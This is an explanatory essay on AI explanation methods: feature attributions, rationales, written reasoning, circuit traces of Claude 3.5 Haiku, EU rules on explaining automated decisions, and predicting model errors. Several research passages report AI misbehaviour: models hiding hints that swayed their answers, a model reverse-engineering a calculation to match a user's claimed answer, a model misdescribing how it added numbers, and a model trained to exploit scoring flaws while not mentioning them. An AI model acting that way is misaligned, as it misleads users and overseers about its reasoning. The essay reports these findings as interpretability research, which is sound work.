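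Neither index shows the steps, because an interaction score describes how features combine in the function, which may not be how they combine in the procedure. *Explaining Explanations* treats implementation invariance as desirable for interactions too, and Integrated Hessians inherits it from Integrated Gradients. When the programs add 47 and 38, the Shapley-Taylor score for every pair of digits is zero because the output is 40 + 7 + 30 + 8, even though the carrying program combines the 7 and the 8 in a single step.

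An index of token pairs would need 499,500 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, and it would still divide any effect that depends on three tokens together.

Grouped attributions give a single score to a set of features. In the 10-20-30 model, scores of 10 for *x*₁, 20 for *x*₂ and 30 for the group containing both predict the output exactly for every combination. You et al. prove that a polynomial never needs more groups than it has terms, but the predictions have errors if there are too few groups or the groups do not match the terms.

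Finding the right groups in a photograph or a document is the hard part. A system by You et al. learns to propose up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing model makes a prediction from each group separately, and the system adds up those predictions using learned weights. The group scores therefore show exactly how the system combined the group predictions into its final output. This takes up to 20 runs of the existing model instead of one, and the scores explain the combined system rather than the original model. They also don't show how the model used the features inside each group to make its prediction.

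For text, an explanation can instead mark pairs of spans. For the album claim, it might link "released in 1997" in the claim to "released on July 1, 1997" in the text, and *No Way Out* to "It". These links resemble Tan's steps much more than a list of important words does. But a model that counts shared words would also depend on "released" and "1997" appearing in both places, so the first link doesn't show that the model compared two dates.

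*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations that mark single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans. It made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two datasets (including the collection of claims that contains the album example), two small language models and three ways of calculating the scores. Every explanation marked the same number of tokens to keep the comparison fair.

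When the researchers deleted the marked tokens, single tokens did best in seven comparisons and pairs of tokens in the other five. Pairs of spans did worse, probably because a span includes words the model didn't need. When the researchers kept only the marked tokens, pairs of spans preserved the label best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. Pairs of spans were also the most useful to a second model that had learned to predict the first model's labels. They came first in nine comparisons and improved the second model's score by up to 7.9 points out of 100 compared with no explanation. Scores were spread most evenly across pairs of tokens, which makes it harder to pick out the few pairs that matter.

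The deletion results don't show that the pairings are right, because these tests use only the set of marked tokens and would give the same results if someone shuffled the partners. Sun and colleagues compared the pairings with ones that people had marked, but that measures plausibility. So the links might make an explanation more useful without describing anything the model linked.

### What the model already knows

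Attributions divide credit among parts of the input, but a model also uses what it learned in training. Suppose a model has learned the album's release date and gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 without the text and 0.92 with it. The Shapley values for the text's two sentences then add up to only 0.02, because the other 0.90 is in the starting value and isn't credited to either sentence. Low scores could therefore mean that the text is irrelevant or that it repeats something the model had already learned.

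*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. The researchers trained three language models further on security documents. They then gave the original and retrained models six passages with each question, three from those documents and three from documents the retrained models had not been trained on.

Four attribution methods ranked the passages. Agreement between the rankings for the original and retrained models ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Three of the methods measure how the probability of the answer changes when passages are removed from the prompt, but removing a passage doesn't remove the same information from the model. The scores from these three methods tended to fall after the extra training.

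The paper treats the changed rankings as a failure because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. This seems too harsh if the score is meant to measure how much the model depends on a passage. A model that can answer without the passage depends on it less, so the passage's score should be lower. The score is misleading only if someone uses it to decide which passages support the answer, for example by discarding a low-scoring document that a reader would need to check the answer.

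The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate the passages that the retrained models had learned from those they had not. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods weren't designed to label sources, so the researchers added rules to turn scores into labels. The scores still did no better than chance when the researchers tried every possible cut-off on two of the models, which makes it less likely that a poor rule caused the result.

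Stored knowledge includes more than facts. The table in the first adding program and the carrying rule in the second are parts of the programs, not the input, so an attribution over the digits couldn't give credit to either.

### Highlights that readers take for reasons

People often read more into a highlight than its definition supports. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg connect this with a 1944 experiment in which people described moving geometric shapes as having emotions and intentions. They argue that people interpret models the same way. For example, someone who sees a translation system repeatedly use masculine forms for "doctor" may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

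According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a highlight can naturally be read as a summary or as evidence. In the first reading, the model selects the important parts of the text and then predicts from them. In the second, it makes a prediction and then selects text that supports it. The second reading can apply even to select-then-predict systems, which seem to fit the first because the predictor receives only the marked text. The selector processes the whole text and could determine a label before it selects anything.

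A selector could then signal the label through the positions of the words it marks, for example by marking the start of a text for one label and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of this by training a separate classifier to predict a system's label from the positions of the marks, without the words. On film reviews with two possible labels, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. This shows that the positions carried information about the label, but not that the predictor used it.

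The marked words can also be reasonable and still omit the real cause. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer was "disappointed" by its length. Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid citing a country as a reason. The selector uses "Iran" to determine the label "negative" but passes on only "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label, but someone disputing the decision would argue about "disappointed" because "Iran" was never marked.

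These systems also tend to be less accurate than similar models that use the whole text. On the film reviews, three of the systems made 13% to 22% more errors.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first labels the full text. The selector then chooses a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label when it receives only the highlighted words. The selector can't influence the decision because the predictor has already made it, and accuracy doesn't suffer because the label comes from the full text. The highlight now means only that these words are enough for the model to give this label, and the check guarantees that they are.

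Many highlights can pass the check, including trivial ones such as the single word "nice" in a long favourable review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore let the user ask why the model chose one label rather than another. In one of their examples, a model labels a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Given only the body of the story, it predicts "business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline switches the label back to science and technology, which shows a developer where the error comes from.

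This remedy makes the evidence reading accurate, but it doesn't show what steps the model took. For the album claim, a highlight of both sentences would pass the check whether the model compared the years or counted shared words. The model might even take different steps to reach "supported" from the highlight than it took on the full text.

### When knowing what mattered is enough

Many people who use attributions don't need to know the steps of the computation. US lenders, for example, must give refused applicants only the main reasons for the decision. For this purpose, implementation invariance is an advantage. If a lender used path-dependent scores with the two trees above, it could tell the same applicant that the main factor was *x*₁ or *x*₂, depending only on which one the tree checked first. The applicant would get the same result from either tree, so the stated reason should also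 be the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues similarly designed their method to explain a network's input-output behaviour. A doctor who sees which part of a retinal image led to a diagnosis can look at that part again, without knowing how the network processed it.

Attributions can also help people discover how a model works. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that analysed molecules, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious, because an atom's neighbours should matter. The scores pointed to a problem, but the researchers found its cause by examining the network's architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

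Attributions are less useful when someone has to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs. The scores of 40, 7, 30 and 8 are correct for both adding programs, but the first has no entry for 147 + 38, while the second only has to add one more column.

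## Procedural explanations

A reader could use a list of steps to tell the two adding programs apart, since only one carries a 1. But such a list doesn't always describe what a program did, and some lists that people call explanations have a different purpose.

Tan sorts the explanations that people write for language tasks into three types, adapting a scheme from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. The types are evidence, such as the two sentences about *No Way Out*; proximal mechanisms, such as his steps for the album claim; and procedures, which are rules that someone can apply directly.

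Tan's example of a procedure comes from a task in which a system decides whether two people named in a sentence are married. For a sentence that mentions "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", the procedure is to check whether "and his wife" appears between the two names. A programmer could code this rule in a minute, but the steps for the album would be much harder to code.

A person could follow the rule without knowing any English. Tan quotes the psychologist Frank Keil, who observed that someone may know how to operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. The rule also fails on sentences that a person who understood them would get right. It wrongly labels Anna and Gisele as married in "Anna's brother Tom and his wife Gisele", because "and his wife" appears between their names too, and it misses the marriage in "Gisele married Tom".

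Tan also claims that evidence alone does not explain, because it doesn't show how it leads to the label. This is right if explaining means showing how. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use "explainability" for understanding why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for understanding how it works inside. A borrower who learns that a low income counted against them knows part of the reason for the output, but nothing about how the system works inside.

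### Three meanings of "the steps"

The steps in an explanation may be the ones the model ran, the ones it wrote down, or ones that a person could repeat. Suppose a program finds sums by looking them up in a table, then prints the steps of column addition after each answer. A pupil could repeat the steps it prints for 47 + 38 and get 85, but the program never added 7 and 8 because it looked up the answer.

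The arithmetic in every line of the message is correct, but the message is a false account of how the program works. If an entry in the table were wrong, a developer who trusted the message would look for the fault in the wrong place.

The program worked differently, but that doesn't matter to a person who only wants to check the sum. Repeatable steps are useful to them even if no model ever ran those steps.

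### Decision trees and rule lists

Some models are simple enough that the steps they run can serve as the explanation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give decision trees as an example of models that are transparent by design. A rule list is a decision tree in which every question either settles the matter or leads to the next question. A lender might use this one:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
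2. Otherwise, if the applicant earns at least $40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has spent at least three years in the same job, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant with no missed payments, an income of $35,000 and five years in the same job matches neither of the first two rules, and the third rule approves the loan. This path is a faithful explanation because these steps are all the model computes, so there is no need to test it by deleting features.

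Even so, the path doesn't directly show what the decision depends on. It includes the applicant's income being below $40,000, which made no difference because the second rule would have approved the same person on a higher income. The payment record and the years in the job are enough to guarantee approval. A reader can work this out from the four rules, but a longer list would take more effort.

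A decision tree with *d* levels of yes-or-no questions can have 2ᵈ endpoints. With 20 levels, that is about a million endpoints, but each decision takes only 20 questions. A person can therefore follow a single decision even when nobody could read the whole tree. A model that adds up the results of 100 six-level trees needs up to 600 questions for one prediction, and the reason for the result is no longer easy to see from the paths.

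The questions in a decision tree also have to mean something to the reader. One question in a tree for photographs might be whether pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.3. A reader could follow such a tree to the end without understanding it, just as they could follow the rule about "and his wife".

A neural network has the same problem on a much larger scale. Anyone who has a model's parameters can see and run every step. But a language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. At one per second, a person would need about 250 years to repeat them, and would get the right token without knowing why it was right.

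### Written reasoning

Language models can also write steps in ordinary words. If a model writes its reasoning before the answer, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can affect it. An explanation the model writes afterwards can't have affected the answer. But even reasoning that comes first may leave out something that affected both the reasoning and the answer.

Models learn how to explain things partly from people's explanations, which have their own weaknesses. Tan cites research from 1977 that found people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. He also cites a study of admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

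Another of his examples comes from a dataset in which annotators explained why one sentence follows from another. One annotator had to explain why a sentence about several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching implies that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the presence of spectators implied a bike competition. The label was right, but the explanation was irrelevant to it.

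Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is C". If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it. If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 6 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%. A careful test also allows for answers that would have changed anyway, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

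Turpin and colleagues (2023) did a well-known early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often for the new question, but the reasoning they produced cited other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models that had such training. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

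If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have contributed to the answer. Mentioning the hint doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, because the test covers only the hint the researchers planted. An auditor who finds no reference to an applicant's sex in a model's reasoning therefore can't conclude that sex had no effect.

### Traced computations

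Researchers can also look for the steps a model takes internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first needed units that a person could interpret. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. They trained a second network to replace the neurons with 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are internal features, unlike the input features that attributions score. To name a unit, the researchers looked at the texts in which it was active. One unit responds to text about law and government in Texas.

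For each prompt, they then calculated how much each active internal feature raised or lowered the others and the output, and drew these influences as links in a graph. They removed the weakest links and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The links are also a kind of attribution, but they connect parts inside the model instead of connecting the input directly to the output.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or boosted groups of features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as expected from the graph. They named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the names or groups to fit the results.

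When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A direct link from Dallas to Austin also provided a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, while suppressing the features for "capital" left them largely unchanged. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this indicates that the model uses the intermediate step. An attribution over the prompt could not have shown this step because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

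### How a model added 36 and 59

The same method produced an unexpected account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. According to the trace, the model used two paths at the same time, rather than memorising every sum, like the program with the table, or carrying digits, like the program that uses the school method.

One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit exactly. A feature that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

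The last-digit path uses a small memorised table, as many people do when adding single digits. Lindsey and colleagues identified the features involved by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features. The reply describes a correct method that anyone can repeat, but the trace shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic separately, directly from training.

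The model wrote this explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying steps first, the answer could have depended on those digits, and the explanation might have been more accurate.

An attribution would mark only the two numbers, whichever method the model used.

The steps also suggest what mistakes the model might make. If the rough path had arrived at 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been off by 10. A program that didn't carry would also answer 85 here. But that program would always get 31 + 42 right, because there is nothing to carry, while a model with a poor estimate could get it wrong. Someone could check this prediction by giving the model many sums and looking at its errors.

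Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in text that doesn't look like addition. In one example, the model had to complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It predicted 1995, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence for their reading of the feature, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If the feature had been important for some other reason, the change could have produced any wrong year.

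### Comparing the trace with the written steps

A trace can also help show whether written reasoning is faithful. Lindsey and colleagues compared two calculations. One required the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed the model working out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. The other required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't calculate that cosine directly.

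In one version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down the result, 0.8, as the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one. Changing the user's answer had no effect on the square root, which the model always got right.

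A reader would have had trouble spotting this from the text alone. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The reasoning would have looked sound to a reader who checked that number, even though the model had worked it out backwards from the hint.

The written account and the trace can also agree. In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked for one more symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The written account it gave after its answer named preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. The trace also showed activity in features for preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

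Traces may be most useful when a model has learned not to mention something. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system. For example, the system gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so its answers to direct questions did not reliably describe its behaviour.

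An internal feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, though, so this doesn't show that they would have found an unknown goal.

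### Objections to traced computations

Lindsey and colleagues found their traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even those traces cover a small part of what the model did. The substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph includes blocks of unexplained activity. The method also takes the model's attention weights as given, so it can show how the model used the hint about the cosine but not why the model attended to it.

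Lindsey and colleagues reply that their examples are meant to show that certain mechanisms exist, not how common they are. The experiments on the original model support this limited claim, especially those where the output changed as predicted. A trace's omissions matter more if someone wants to use it to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that there isn't one, since their method could easily have missed it.

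Another objection, made by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, is that the features found by a network such as a sparse autoencoder are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. Similarly, a place on a map can be described accurately by how far north and east it is or by its distance and direction from a fixed point, but the place itself is not made of either set of parts.

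Hu and colleagues also warn that altering a part of a network can show that it matters without showing what it does. In their example, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The immediate effect comes partly from disruption to other regions, so it doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song. Similarly, when researchers switch off some attention components in a language model, later ones partly compensate, so the disabled components may look less important than they were.

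Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which other quantities should change and which should not. The experiments with Dallas and the journal meet this standard fairly well, because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer and suppressing "capital" did not change "Texas".

To address the problem of multiple decompositions, they suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs and levels of description. They cite work in which separately trained autoencoders had different individual features, but the larger spaces those features covered were reproducible. Other work found that a model's overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent as the parts that carried it out changed. If the same is true of addition, the claim that the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit is safer than any claim about a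 particular feature.

Tracing also takes a lot of work. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. Each graph explains a single output token. At one hour per token, an answer of 300 tokens would take 300 hours, and reasoning models often write thousands of words. Anthropic hopes that better methods and help from AI systems will reduce this work. Lindsey and colleagues add that a finished graph can quickly lead researchers to a hypothesis that nobody would have guessed, which they can then test with tools that take less work.

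For now, people can use traces to investigate a few important outputs but not to explain every answer a model gives. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Explanations in different forms are hard to compare because each form has its own tests, but all of them should help someone predict the model's behaviour. Tan, citing earlier work in psychology, notes that a person who can explain in detail why a car starts can probably also predict what will happen if part of the engine is missing.

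Hong and Roth compared attributions with written reasoning by testing how well each helped the language model GPT-5-mini predict a smaller model's answers. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. They gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of the smaller model's answer to the first question and had it predict the answer to the second. The table shows by how many percentage points each type of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

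| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

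An explanation that the model wrote after its answer helped much less than naming one sentence from the passage, so procedural explanations are not better as a group. It also did much worse than reasoning written before the answer, but timing may not be the only reason, since Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification after the answer and step-by-step reasoning before it. Fluency didn't help much. When a language model rewrote the attributions as natural sentences, the gain was far smaller than when a fixed template quoted the influential sentence.

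In one case, the second question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the smaller model would give a date. With the smaller model's reasoning on the first question, which had noted the mismatch, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the smaller model would decline to answer.

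In another case, the reasoning made GPT-5-mini's prediction worse. The reasoning stated that El Temür had supposedly poisoned Kusala. The second question asked who people thought had killed a different man, Tugh Temür. The reasoning made the smaller model seem more careful than it was, so GPT-5-mini expected it to notice the difference and decline to answer, but the smaller model answered "El Temür".

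Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the larger models' answers, with and without the larger models' explanations. Reasoning written before the answer was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped. Attributions often lost the advantages they had in the first test, so the ranking in the table partly depends on how someone uses the explanation.

The results come from fairly small models, and the predictor was another language model. Hong and Roth don't settle how closely its predictions match those of people. They also changed the question but not the passage, so the test doesn't show whether an explanation would help someone predict the effect of a new date in the album text.

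An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful. Someone who believed Claude's false claim that it carries the 1 would still correctly predict that it answers 85 to 47 + 38, since carrying and Claude's actual method both give the right sum. The claim would mislead them only about sums that Claude gets wrong.

### The procedure that EU law requires a company to explain

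US lenders only have to give an applicant the main reasons for a refusal. In the European Union, a person may also have a right to an explanation of the procedure. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025.

According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to do.

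datenschutz notizen, a German site on data protection, quotes the central passage of the judgment. A person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The press release adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them.

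The word "actually" seems to rule out a convincing account of steps the system didn't take, such as the message from the program that looks up its sums. An attribution could help show which data mattered, but a list of scores wouldn't by itself show how the system used that data.

The firm also can't meet the requirement by disclosing everything. According to the press release, communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the court took the same view of a complex mathematical formula. A complete trace of a large neural network would presumably fail for the same reason, even if someone could produce one.

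The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. This would show how the result depends on the data, which would help the customer challenge the decision, but it wouldn't describe the procedure.

A lender that uses a short rule list can easily meet both demands. It can give the applicant the rules, show which one decided the case, and point out that a higher income would have made no difference. A company using a large network would have to describe the system's general principles and give examples of changes that would have altered the result. It would then need evidence that its description matches what the network does.

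A company can't refuse to explain the procedure simply because it is a trade secret. It has to give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars member states from denying access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

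## Whether an explanation can show that a prediction is correct

A lender can describe its procedure accurately and concisely, as EU law requires, and still refuse someone who would have repaid the loan. A description of the lender's model doesn't show whether that person would have repaid, because that is a fact about the person.

An attribution method calculates its scores from the model *f*, the input *x* and a baseline *x*′. Whether a prediction is true also depends on the world, which the method does not take into account. If the model, input and baseline stay the same, the scores stay the same whether the prediction is true or false. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls explanations of black-box models "summary statistics of the predictions".

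### One X-ray and two diagnoses

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, a heat map marks a pale patch in the lower right lung, and a laboratory test then confirms pneumonia. A tumour can look much the same on an X-ray. If the patch had been a tumour instead, but the image and the network had been identical, the prediction would have been wrong. The heat map would still have been the same, because it is computed only from the image and the network.

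A more faithful method wouldn't help. Even a complete trace of the network's calculation would be the same for both patients.

The network learned from true diagnoses, but only those of earlier patients. An attribution method can also score how much each part of the input contributes to the network's error, which is the gap between its output and the true diagnosis. Those scores would differ between the two patients, but calculating them requires already knowing the diagnosis.

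### Confidence scores have the same limit

This argument shows that an attribution can't establish whether a particular prediction is correct. Some attributions might still accompany correct predictions more often than others. Confidence, for example, can be a useful guide to correctness, even though the network's confidence is also 0.9 for both patients. If a network is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

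For example, suppose the network correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 X-rays. The heat map falls mainly on the lungs in 78 of them, and the network is right on 70 of these (90%). The heat map falls elsewhere in the other 22, and the network is right on only 10 of these (45%). Finding this difference requires knowing the true diagnoses of enough earlier patients. The heat maps might also add nothing new, because the network's confidence might already be low for the 22 images. A fair test therefore has to compare predictions of correctness that use the attributions with predictions that use confidence alone.

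Some measures that sound like signs of correctness measure only the model's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes explanations that guarantee a minimum level of confidence. On one dataset, making the explanations less than 6% longer raised that minimum by about 0.21. Because the guarantee covers only confidence, it can also hold when the prediction is wrong.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a reliability score that measures how well explanations agree across several models that make equivalent predictions. When the score was above 0.7, the explanation had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with a further model's, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. This is useful to a lender who wants to give reasons that don't depend on which model it chose. But models that make the same predictions also make the same mistakes and can agree about the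 reasons for them, so a high score doesn't show that a prediction is correct.

### Predicting errors from attributions

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested whether attributions help predict which answers are wrong. They gave three unfamiliar sets of questions to a language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. In the adversarial set, each passage had an extra sentence that contained a wrong answer and shared many words with the question.

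They used LIME or SHAP to score every word, then added up the scores by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question or verbs in the passage. A second model, called a calibrator, learned from 500 labelled examples to predict whether an answer was right. The table shows the percentage of answers that each approach correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Information used | Adversarial questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
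|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 62.6 | 67.0 | 63.1 |
| Confidence, lengths and word types | 63.6 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| The same, plus SHAP | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, plus LIME | 70.3 | 72.0 | 65.7 |

The second row is the important comparison because it uses the same facts about the text without the attributions. LIME added 6.7 percentage points on the adversarial questions but only about one point on each of the others. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement over plain confidence came from the facts about the text.

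The large gain on the adversarial questions makes sense because a distracting sentence may match a question in everything except a name, and a model that gives the name little weight is more likely to choose the wrong answer. When the system answered only the quarter of these questions that the calibrator rated most reliable, its answers scored 92.3 out of 100 with LIME, 82.9 without attributions, and 72.4 with confidence alone.

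The pattern didn't always hold for other questions. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA did slightly better than plain confidence on HotpotQA, but slightly worse on the adversarial questions. Someone who sees a single attribution, with no labelled examples of similar cases, has even less evidence for judging whether the prediction is correct.

### Predicting errors from written reasoning

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) asked the same question about explanations that language models write. They checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning that the supplied text supported it, and consistent, meaning that it led to the model's answer.

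One test used short artificial passages about who was a student or a plumber and who spent time with whom. An early version of InstructGPT, which answered first and explained afterwards, got 54.8% of the answers right. The answer followed from the explanation in 95.2% of cases, so checking for this consistency did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. But only 51.6% of the explanations were factual, and judging an answer right if its explanation was factual and wrong otherwise would have been correct 89.6% of the time.

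Ye and Durrett then went through the model's five most probable answers in order and rejected each one whose explanation didn't match the passage. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check works because the passage supplies information that the explanation alone doesn't.

This is harder with real text, because a true statement rarely repeats a sentence word for word. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Ye and Durrett used the proportion of words shared between the explanation and the text as a rough measure of whether the explanation was factual. With 128 labelled examples, adjusting the model's probabilities raised its accuracy to 65.4%, and adding the shared-word score raised it to 68.5%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models write false explanations. But the method requires only a text to check the explanation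 against.

### Predicting errors from internal steps

More recently, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of error in the computations of a language model with 8 billion parameters as it solved problems in written steps. For each step, they drew a graph of the influences among the model's internal features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They summarised each graph with measurements such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from these measurements.

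On arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the model's highest output probability and 0.76 for the best alternative tested. On school maths problems, the figures were 0.70, 0.55 and 0.63, respectively. The classifier used the output probability as well as measurements from the graph, so these results show how much the graph adds to that probability, not how well it works alone.

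A clear improvement in AUROC can still leave many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the school problems, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. The problem is worse when errors are rare. In a test with true-or-false expressions, only 0.2% of steps were wrong, and catching 95% of them meant flagging 79% of the correct steps. In 100,000 steps, the classifier would catch 190 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

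Zhao and colleagues also found that the signs of error differed greatly between kinds of task, so a classifier needs examples from the kind of task it will be used on. They say their method takes too much computing for everyday checking, and present it mainly as a way for developers to study failures. In some cases, they corrected a wrong step by changing a single internal feature, which suggests that the graph showed part of the cause.

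Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found similar differences when language models answered questions from retrieved documents. They compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three datasets. In the graphs for right answers, influence tended to travel along longer paths and spread over more of the text. In the graphs for wrong answers, influence tended to depend on a few points, and the models did more of their processing in the early layers. The researchers think the models often matched the surface wording of a question instead of working out its meaning. These differences between groups don't by themselves show how reliably a graph could identify a single wrong answer.

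### What a person has to know already

Someone who knows something about the subject or the data can also use an attribution without a trained calibrator. DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray networks, for instance, relied partly on the lettering at the edge of the image. Anyone who knows that lettering doesn't cause disease has a reason to trust such a network less.

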